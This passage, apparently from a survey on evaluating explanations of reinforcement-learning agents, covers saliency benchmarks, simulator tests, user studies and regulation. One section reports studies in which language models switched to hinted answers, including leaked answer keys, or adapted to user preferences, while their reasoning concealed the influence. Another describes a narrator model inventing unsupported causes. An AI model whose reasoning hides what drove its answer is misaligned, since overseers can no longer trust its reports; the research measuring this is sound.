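Deletion scores mislead when the altered observation never occurs in play, just as attributions based on independent draws can. If a neural network changed route because the lamp was off on a wet floor, the lamp would get a high score, but the test would have measured the network's reaction to a strange input instead of what determines its route on real trips. Huber and colleagues ran into this problem with Atari agents, some of which gave large negative values to a fully hidden screen, making several average scores negative.

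A score that measures only the next action also misses delayed effects. The agent that carries a key to the lock of the same colour is an example. If an analyst changes the key's colour in the frame where the agent picks it up, the agent may well take the same next action but turn the wrong way fifty steps later. To measure this, the analyst has to let the episode run to its end after the change. A less demanding substitute is to learn the link between moments and outcomes from recordings. Cheng and colleagues describe two such methods. AIRS trains a network to estimate how much each state in a trajectory contributed to the final reward. Deep State Identifier learns to predict returns and then masks states to find the important ones. The estimates from both methods are also explanations, so they need testing too.

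### What the benchmarks found

Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test. They started from a fully hidden screen, restored 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the image) and recorded the agent's output for its original action at each step. A good map should make the output recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They hid the pixels with either black or random values and measured both the action value Q and the advantage. These are the averages for Pac-Man.

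| Method | Q, black | Q, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE (many random masks) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings, but no method did well on all four measures. Black patches scored almost six times as high as a random map when the test also used black, but lower than a random map when the test used random values. With grey patches, the pattern reversed. The score for Q with random values rose to 2.98, and the scores with black fell to around the level of a random map. The scores depended largely on whether a method hid pixels in the same way as the test.

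In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat the standard version of every method on the advantage with random values. The margins were tiny (0.40 against 0.38, and 0.89 against 0.87), and scores varied far more between states. The result therefore shows that this version of the test couldn't distinguish the methods from noise, not that their maps are worthless.

The split between Q and advantage is easier to interpret. SARFA was best for the advantage with black, and none of its maps that the researchers looked at marked the game's displayed score, while the other methods regularly marked it. The score is a good sign of how well the game is going, so it affects Q, but it helps little in choosing between moves.

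*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares seven explanation methods on four environments with numerical readings, and five of those methods on two Atari games. Two measures set readings to zero and record how often the agent keeps its action. Two others add a little random noise and record how much the output changes. A fifth measures how unstable the explanation is when the input changes slightly. The table shows the results for Cart Pole, in which the agent has to balance a pole on a cart.

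| Method | Action kept, top readings zeroed (low is better) | Action kept, bottom readings zeroed (high is better) | Output change, noise in top readings (high is better) | Output change, noise in bottom readings (low is better) | Instability (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
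| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |
| Blur method | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced, fits a set of decision trees to the agent's recorded actions and calculates Shapley values for the trees. It was clearly the best method when the test set readings to zero, but it failed when the test added noise. Adding noise to the readings it ranked highest changed the network's output less than adding noise to those it ranked lowest. LIME came last on the zeroing test and close to the best on the noise measures.

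Xiong and colleagues blame the noise measures, which they consider imprecise. That may be partly right, but the two tests also measure different things. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, so gradient methods have an advantage when the test makes small changes. Zeroing is a large change, and in Cart Pole it isn't neutral, because zeros mean a centred, motionless cart and an upright pole. The scoring was also generous to methods whose scores can be negative, because the researchers ranked readings both by size and by signed value and kept the better result.

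Designers are safer choosing the replacement and the output that match the question, testing a few methods on their own agent, and always including a random ranking for comparison. They can't pick a method by its average rank in tables like these.

### Intervening in the simulator

With a simulator, an analyst can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and nothing else. The analyst can switch the lamp on and off in each of the four combinations of floor and battery. In each combination, the robot takes the same route whether the lamp is on or off, so the lamp's 4.2 does not measure influence on the policy. A developer can therefore remove the lamp, although a person in the corridor can still use it to predict the robot because it carries information about the floor.

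The experiment has to vary the lamp and the floor independently. If the analyst dried the floor and let the lamp turn off automatically, the robot would switch to the short route, and the lamp would seem to have caused the change.

Fixing a fault that an explanation identifies is another way to test the explanation. Xiong and colleagues describe bots for the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that made a basic attack twice before using a special skill, where an expert would attack once. TabularSHAP attributed the delay to a reading that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced this reading to a programming error: after an attack, the game no longer registered the bot as standing on the ground. After they fixed the error, the bots learned the expert sequence. This result is better evidence for the explanation than any masking score, although the bots had also trained further. A comparison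 with bots given the same training without the fix could have ruled out the extra training as the cause.

Interventions test an explanation only for the kinds of states in which the analyst tries them. Atrey and colleagues needed many edited game states to refute explanations that had looked obvious on video.

### Planting a known cause

Nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary agent's behaviour. An analyst can still test an explanation method by training an agent in which some behaviour has a known cause, then checking whether the method finds it. Greydanus and colleagues did this with hint pixels, and Nautiyal used a made-up word to test BehaviorTrace.

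*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows why this is a useful addition to weight randomisation. It uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, because it highlighted the object that mattered and its maps for the trained and random networks looked different. The same method had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test on ordinary photographs. Results of the randomisation test therefore depend on the images as well as the method. If a picture has one prominent object, a map that outlines it can look much the same for any network.

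The delivery robot's team could plant a cause by turning the lamp on and off at random and adding a reward bonus of 2 for taking the long route while it is on. On a dry floor with a full battery, Long would then be worth 7 with the lamp on, compared with 6.5 for Short, and a well-trained robot would switch to Long. In the other three conditions, the bonus is too small to change the robot's choice or the robot takes Long anyway. A sound attribution method should mark the lamp as a reason for taking Long on a dry floor.

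The test should also include the original robot, where the lamp has no influence. The method that gave the lamp 4.2 would easily find the planted cause, because the lamp is now random and carries no information about the floor. Its tendency to credit features that the policy ignores would show up only with the original robot.

The analyst also has to confirm that the agent learned the planted behaviour before blaming a method for missing it. Success with a single lamp is weak evidence that a method could find a cause spread over hundreds of pixels or several past frames.

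### Repeating over states, checkpoints and seeds

The first check is to rerun the method on the same agent in the same state, because methods that draw random samples, such as LIME and RISE, can give different scores each time. The second is to change the state slightly and see how much the explanation changes. The instability measure in *XRL-Bench* divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input, and takes the largest value among nearby inputs. In Cart Pole, the blur method's explanations were about four times as unstable as those from integrated gradients.

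Stability is easy to overrate as a sign that an explanation is true. An edge detector's output is very stable but explains nothing about the agent. A true explanation may also have to change abruptly, for instance when a car reaches the distance at which it starts to brake. Instability is most suspicious where the agent's outputs hardly change.

Separate training runs can learn different preferences, as AlphaZero's did, so an explanation that is true of one agent may not be true of another trained the same way. Repeating the analysis on other checkpoints and training seeds shows which of them the explanation holds for. Teams should also rerun the tests each time they update an agent.

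### Reasoning text as an explanation

Many language models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they answer. The text reads like an explanation of the answer, and researchers can test it as one. The usual experiment plants a cause:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example a professor's opinion.
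3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning text gives the hint as a reason.

In one number-sequence problem in *CRoS* (2026), seven models all switched from the correct answer, 1, to 0, the answer suggested by a hint. Most then justified 0 without mentioning the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases where the hint was text. The main judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

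These percentages depend heavily on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared Sonnet with a two-stage classifier that searches for key phrases and passes the remaining cases to three other language models.

| Hint | Two-stage classifier | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
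| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Most of the disagreement is over texts that mention the hint but don't treat it as a reason. For example, if the reasoning notes the professor's view, works through the problem and arrives at the professor's answer, a phrase search counts that as acknowledgement. An explanation needs to meet the stricter standard of treating the hint as a reason. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one judge and seventh under the other.

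It also makes older figures hard to compare with newer ones. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues that gave 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. The newer hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed and the model may have changed, so the rise is not evidence of progress. Another weakness of the protocol is that a model may switch answers because of any added text, and some of those switches will land on the hinted option by chance, in which case the reasoning is right to leave the hint out.

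Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and in neither the reasoning nor the answer in 11.8%. Leaving the hint out of the answer needn't be concealment, since answers normally omit working, but the answer alone is a poor account of what caused it.

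Agents also pick up information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models questions with two defensible sides, along with evidence of which side the user preferred. The evidence appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to adapt to it. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the evidence was in a tool result than in a message, and less often for raw material than for summaries. The gap between messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

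Part of this gap may be coincidence. Each question appeared with both preferences, so a model that always took a side and ignored the evidence would match it about half the time. Models actually matched it 58% of the time when it came as summaries in messages and 43% when it came as raw material from tools. If models ignored the tool results more often, more of those matches were accidental, with no decision to match the evidence that could have appeared in the reasoning.

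Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps a reader detect answers that followed the preference. The reader was another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, which scored between 0.71 and 0.73 with the reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the reasoning, it scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower when the evidence was in messages, and its score did not clearly differ when the evidence was in tool results.

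Researchers have to change the text to find out whether the answer depends on it, because counting mentions can't show this. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment on arithmetic problems with a hint in both the prompt and the reasoning. Researchers altered the hint in one place at a time and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. As ordinary reinforcement learning went on, the effect of changing the prompt grew relative to the effect of changing the reasoning. The model was increasingly using the hint directly from the prompt, so its written steps became a less accurate account of how it reached the answer.

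Hint experiments test only one known influence, but an ordinary prompt contains many. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore tests explanations on real prompts by changing the part an explanation names and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. One prompt contradicted the historical record about Woodrow Wilson's neutrality. In 27 of 30 samples, the reasoning didn't mention how the story would portray Wilson, and in the other three it treated his neutrality as fact. In these tests, interpretability tools did no better than the transcript alone, but the tests used only one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B.

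### The tests compared

| Test | What failing it shows | What passing it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The explanation depends too little on what the network learned | That it is right about this network |
| Remove or restore top-ranked features | The ranking doesn't match the agent's response to this kind of replacement | That the ranking holds for other replacements, or for observations that occur in play |
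| Change the supposed cause in the simulator | The cause doesn't have the claimed effect in the states tested | That it has the effect elsewhere, or that there are no other causes |
| Plant a known cause, with a feature that has no influence for comparison | The method misses a real cause or credits a false one | That it can find subtler causes in ordinary agents |
| Repeat on the same state and nearby states | The explanation depends on chance or on details that don't affect the agent | That it is true, since a wrong explanation can be stable |
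| Repeat over checkpoints and seeds | The explanation doesn't apply to other versions of the agent | That it will apply to the next version |
| Insert a hint and read the reasoning text | The text leaves out something that changed the answer | That the text includes every other influence |
| Change the reasoning text | The answer depends little on the part changed | That the text is a complete account of the answer |

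## Presenting explanations to the people who need them

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still mislead its reader about the agent. For example, three accurate clips of the delivery robot all fit the false rule "Long if the battery is full". User studies can reveal such misunderstandings, but few researchers run them. Of the 238 works that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 (23%) include a user study. By a separate count, 55 works compare their method with another way of explaining agents. A designer choosing between two methods will therefore seldom find a study that tested both on people.

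### Measuring what people can do

Many user studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings show people's opinions but not whether the explanation helps them do anything. In the COViz study, for instance, satisfaction didn't rise with accuracy. Ratings may also depend on how the question is worded and who answers it.

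Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure behaviour and keep ratings as a supplement. The table applies their main proposals to the delivery robot and, in the third row, to the robot that fetches boxes.

| Task | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | "The floor is wet and the battery is low. Which route will the robot take?" | People may guess correctly, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
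| Name the goal | "Does this robot try to save time, avoid damage or save its battery?" | Needs several agents trained on different rewards |
| Name the next subgoal | "Which box will the robot fetch next?" | Researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal |
| Change the agent's action | "What would make the robot take the short route?" | Checking for the smallest change takes a lot of computing |
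| Complete a task with the agent | Count deliveries when an operator can overrule the robot | People may do well without any explanation |
| Avoid conflicts with the agent | Count how often the operator and the robot get in each other's way | Conflicts are hard to measure |

Each task also limits what the explanation can contain. An explanation that states the next action makes a prediction test pointless, and a counterfactual explanation gives away what would change the action. Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining one set of situations and testing people on another. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses the goal task to compare explanation methods.

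Two more tasks are closer to decisions people face at work. An executive may have to choose the better of two agents, and a developer may have to find a fault. Olson and colleagues counted how many people could pick out a flawed agent before and after seeing counterfactual states. Counts like these are easier to act on than an average trust score because they measure how often people would choose correctly.

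A prediction test needs the right mix of situations. On randomly drawn trips, someone who believes "Long if the floor is wet" is almost always right, because the exception is rare. Testing the four combinations of floor and battery equally often exposes the mistake, but the total score doesn't show what the person believes. They would score 75%, as would someone who expects Short every time or who believes "Long if the battery is full". Each is wrong about a different combination, so the team can tell these beliefs apart by checking the answers for each combination separately.

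Researchers also need a group that sees no explanation, because an explanation can do harm, as two of the three kinds of saliency map did for the chess players. The RACCER study had no such group.

### Saliency maps, reward bars and summaries

Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people with no training in AI into four groups and had them all watch the same agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the predicted reward of each type, one saw both, and one saw neither. The researchers scored the participants' descriptions of how the agent worked. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither.

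However, people who saw both explanations had a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. They were better at describing the agent in general, but this didn't reliably help them predict what it would do next. The display that scores best for understanding may therefore not be the best one for an operator who needs to react quickly.

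Choosing important states for a policy summary can help people more than adding saliency maps. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed people summaries of agents playing Pac-Man. Some summaries contained important states, chosen with a version of HIGHLIGHTS, and others contained random states. Half of each kind also included saliency maps. People understood the agents significantly better after seeing the important states, but in most cases the maps brought no significant improvement. Saliency maps can show what information an agent relied on, and there was some evidence that they helped people recognise this.

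Reward bars have done better in this role. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in which people had to work out agents' priorities. The bars were generally more useful than the policy summaries, but adding the summaries improved people's understanding further when an agent's preferences differed only slightly. This fits the COViz study, where bars and video also worked best together. In both cases, the researchers asked about priorities, which reward bars show almost directly, so the results are weaker evidence that bars would help someone find a broken sensor.

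Most of these participants were lay people judging a game or a simulation. In *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making* (2023), Nagendran and colleagues instead asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. Each doctor saw some cases with no advice, some with the doses that other doctors had prescribed, some with a suggestion from an AI system, and some with an AI suggestion and an explanation showing how important each of the patient's features was.

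The AI's suggestions significantly changed the doctors' prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not increase this influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanations were also unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, which supports the case against relying on ratings. More influence would not necessarily have been better, because a good explanation should make doctors follow sound advice more often and unsound advice less often. These two effects could cancel out in an average, so a study needs some cases with advice known to be wrong to distinguish them.

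### Teaching people to predict an agent

Someone who will work beside a robot for a year may have time for a short course. Researchers have built such courses from demonstrations, starting with simple trade-offs and adding others step by step. The learner watches the robot in several situations, then predicts its path in a new one and sees the correct path after a mistake. Narayan (2025) reports in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* that earlier studies by Lee and colleagues found that both ordering the lessons and giving feedback on tests improved people's predictions.

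To choose the demonstrations, the course designer works out what each one reveals about the reward. Suppose a learner knows the delivery robot's accident rates but not its rewards. Let D be the reward for a delivery, P the penalty for an accident and c the cost of a step. If the robot takes Long on a wet floor with a full battery, then

D − 5c ≥ 0.6D − 0.4P − 2c, which simplifies to D + P ≥ 7.5c.

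If it takes Short on a dry floor with a full battery, the same calculation gives D + P ≤ 60c. After two demonstrations, the learner knows that a delivery instead of an accident is worth between 7.5 and 60 steps to the robot. (The true value is 30.)

The two low-battery conditions add nothing to this estimate because Short is both quicker and less risky there, so the robot would choose it for any positive D, P and c. Yet HIGHLIGHTS ranks a dry floor with a low battery as the most important state. A summary that shows where mistakes have serious consequences may not be a good way to teach what the robot values, though a learner who doesn't know the accident rates would still need to see what a low battery changes.

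Narayan tested whether people learn more by explaining and correcting mistakes. Teachers sometimes ask pupils to do this with a wrong solution, and studies in mathematics classes have found that it can help pupils remember a topic. Narayan used two grid games. In one, a taxi delivers a package and gets an extra penalty for driving through mud. Simple shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about them. One group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained its prediction in writing, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong paths came from common mistakes in earlier data, such as driving through mud as if the penalty were smaller than that for two extra moves.

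Of the 39 participants, 30 came back for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The groups didn't differ significantly on either test in correct answers or in the reward lost through wrong ones. The groups also gave similar ratings for mental effort and for how much the lessons had improved their understanding.

The thesis's abstract nevertheless reports that wrong examples and written reasoning improved retention. On average, both of these groups gave more correct answers on the second test than on the first, while the control group gave fewer. But differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for lost reward). With about ten people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in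 teaching method, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. Five of the 13 people who had only explained their predictions also failed to return, compared with two in each of the other groups.

Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, while only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. Those 15 generally predicted the robot's behavior better, although the other groups were too small for a firm comparison. These results support courses that make trade-offs explicit.

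### Asking the user for demonstrations

An explanation can also show a person what a robot has not learned. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns its reward function from human demonstrations. For example, a person might show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, keeping the cup upright each time but passing a laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was busy watching the cup.

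Their model of the demonstrator shows why. The probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) measures a feature such as distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. If this product is near zero, either factor could be the reason, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't settle which.

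The robot therefore looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the demonstrator were controlling them. To judge this, it compares the demonstrations with simulated ones in which the demonstrator either attends to the feature or ignores it. It then names the feature using a sentence template, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high β and the other features a low β.

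Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each participant knew the task's four objectives and taught the robot under three conditions: without guidance, after watching it perform the task, and after it named a feature. In the last condition, the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the message, not the robot's ability to find gaps. The table shows the average change in the quality of the learned reward, on a normalised scale.

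| What the person received | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| The name of the uncertain feature, but without the special weighting | −0.017 |

The last row changes the interpretation, because without the weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation were no more useful than the others. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the learning algorithm an assumption about where the person's attention had been. The explanation justifies that assumption, since people who only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had trouble with.

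Naming the feature did not significantly reduce mental workload. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred watching the robot found it easier to slightly correct a path than to respond to an abstract description of the problem.

### Letting people ask their own questions

A fixed explanation covers only the question its designer expected. ASQ-IT, a 2024 tool described by Rachum and colleagues, lets people search an agent's recorded behaviour. A user might ask for scenes in which a car starts behind another in the first lane and ends in the fourth, and the tool plays the matching clips. The clips show only what really happened, but the user has to think of a condition the tool can search for.

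A language model could accept questions in ordinary words instead. The best evidence on this comes from planning, where a program uses a model of the task to search for a sequence of actions, rather than from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon. The family had 19 goals, such as cooking dinner or taking the children to a match, and time for only some of them. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find a plan with as many points as possible.

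When someone asked why a goal was missing, a program calculated which other goals conflicted with it, and when they asked how to include it, the program calculated which goals to give up. Two groups received answers based on these same calculations. One group of 65 people chose from set questions and received answers from templates. The other 66 people could type questions freely or choose from suggestions, and language models translated their questions for the program and put its results into ordinary sentences.

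| | Templates | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average points (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Questions per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference of 0.3 points was not significant. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to 1.8 points, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. Participants still rated the language-model version as significantly more helpful. In that group, people who asked more questions scored higher. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversation helps, but more capable or motivated participants may have asked more questions.

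In the study's pilot, lay users struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added a language model that suggested up to three at a time. Participants took about 62% of their questions from these suggestions. A tool for explaining agents might use the same approach to bring up rare conditions, for example by suggesting "What will the robot do if the battery is low?"

Translation also introduced errors. The system correctly identified both the type and subject of 91 of the 100 questions checked. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the final sentences accurately reported the program's results, although fluent wording can do the most harm at this step.

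### How a narrator adds claims

Suppose a language model receives this record of the delivery robot's decision: wet floor, full battery, lamp on, Long worth 5 and Short worth −4. It might write: "The warning lamp alerted the robot to the slippery floor. Having fallen here before, it decided to play it safe." The record supports neither sentence, though both sound reasonable. The lamp was on, but it has no effect on this robot. The record contains no earlier falls. The robot doesn't play it safe in general, since it accepts a 5% risk of falling on dry floors to save three steps.

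Claims like these arise because a language model produces text that resembles human explanations, which usually include a cause, some history and an intention. If the record lacks one of these, the model can invent a plausible one. It can also omit something that matters, such as the drawbacks of the longer route. A user without access to the record has no reason to doubt the result, and satisfaction ratings won't reveal the problem, because a smooth, specific story is pleasant to read.

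A team can limit the harm by calculating the explanation first and letting the language model only rephrase it. Ordinary software can fill in the numbers, and the team can reject any sentence that doesn't correspond to an entry in the record. The team can also test the language model with altered records. If the record is changed to show that the lamp had no effect in an experiment, the lamp should disappear from the list of reasons. If the main advantage in the record is changed from damage to time, the explanation should change too. Templates are the right baseline for comparison, because the planning study found no significant performance advantage from replacing them.

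### One decision for three readers

The robot has set off on the long route, on a wet floor with a full battery. An operator has to decide whether to overrule it and may have only a few seconds. The operator's display could read:

> The robot is taking the long route because the floor is wet. This takes 5 steps instead of 2. If the battery is low, the robot will take the short route and fall 4 times in 10, so it is safer to keep it parked until the floor is dry.

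The explanation includes the last sentence, which isn't about the present decision, because an operator who sees only the first would probably learn "wet floor means long route", a rule that fails in the highest-risk condition. Both routes have negative returns there, so it is better not to send the robot at all if a late delivery carries no penalty.

A developer has to decide whether the behaviour is correct and what to change if it isn't:

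> The Long route is worth 5 and the Short route −4. Damage contributes +8 to the difference of 9, delivery +4 and time −3. Changing the floor or battery reading switches the route, but changing the lamp reading does not.

This version needs a link to the checkpoint and the full record. It also has to state whether the values come from the agent's own critic or from simulated trips, since the two can differ.

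An auditor has to judge whether the evidence supports approval, so a single decision is only an entry point:

> The robot took the route with no accident risk in this condition. The alternative has a 40% risk. Over all conditions, the expected number of falls is 48 in 1,000 trips: 36 with a dry floor and full battery, 4 with a dry floor and low battery, and 8 with a wet floor and low battery.

The auditor should also know how many trips each figure is based on. A log of 1,000 trips contains only about 20 with a wet floor and a low battery. An estimated risk of 40% from 20 trips has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the team needs to run more tests under these conditions before anyone relies on the figure. The auditor's version should include the faithfulness tests, including those the explanation failed.

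All three versions describe the same agent, and none contradicts another. A team can check this by generating them from one record instead of writing them separately. The team should also test each version with its readers to see whether operators overrule the robot at the right times, developers find a planted fault, and auditors notice missing evidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act deal directly with explanations, and both concern high-risk systems. Such systems include those used in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

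Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the systems' output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't prescribe saliency maps, counterfactuals or any other technique. For an agent, a plain statement of the conditions in which it fails may do more to meet the requirement than an attribution for every action.

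Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right is subject to exceptions in EU and national law, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

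The delivery robot's choice of corridor is unlikely to meet these conditions. An agent that assigns shifts to warehouse workers based on their past behaviour could meet them, because Annex III covers this use. A worker who lost shifts could then ask what part the agent played in that decision. A list of influential features would be an incomplete answer, because it wouldn't show whether a manager had reviewed the agent's output or had the power to change it.

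Amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and that the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 13 is among the postponed requirements. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and may have a different deadline, so deployers should check the amended text.

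### Recording what the agent optimises

An auditor may also need to know who chose the reward and why, which explanations of individual decisions don't show. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) propose recording this in a reward report, which describes what a system optimises, the assumptions behind that choice, the people and organisations it affects, how the team built and evaluated it, and how the team will monitor it. The team updates the report whenever the system or its purpose changes. Updates matter because agents can change the environment they later learn from, so a description written at launch may soon be out of date.

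For the delivery robot, the report would list the rewards of +10, −1 and −20 and the reasons for each. It could also show how much the robot's route depends on them. The earlier limit of D + P ≤ 60c means that the robot takes the short route on a dry floor with a full battery unless the accident penalty exceeds 50. If the team raised the penalty from 20 to 60 and retrained the robot successfully, it would take the long route in those conditions. Accidents would fall from 4.8% of trips to 1.2%, and the average trip would grow from 2.54 steps to 4.7. An auditor with these figures can ask whether the time saved justifies the additional accidents, and who made that decision.
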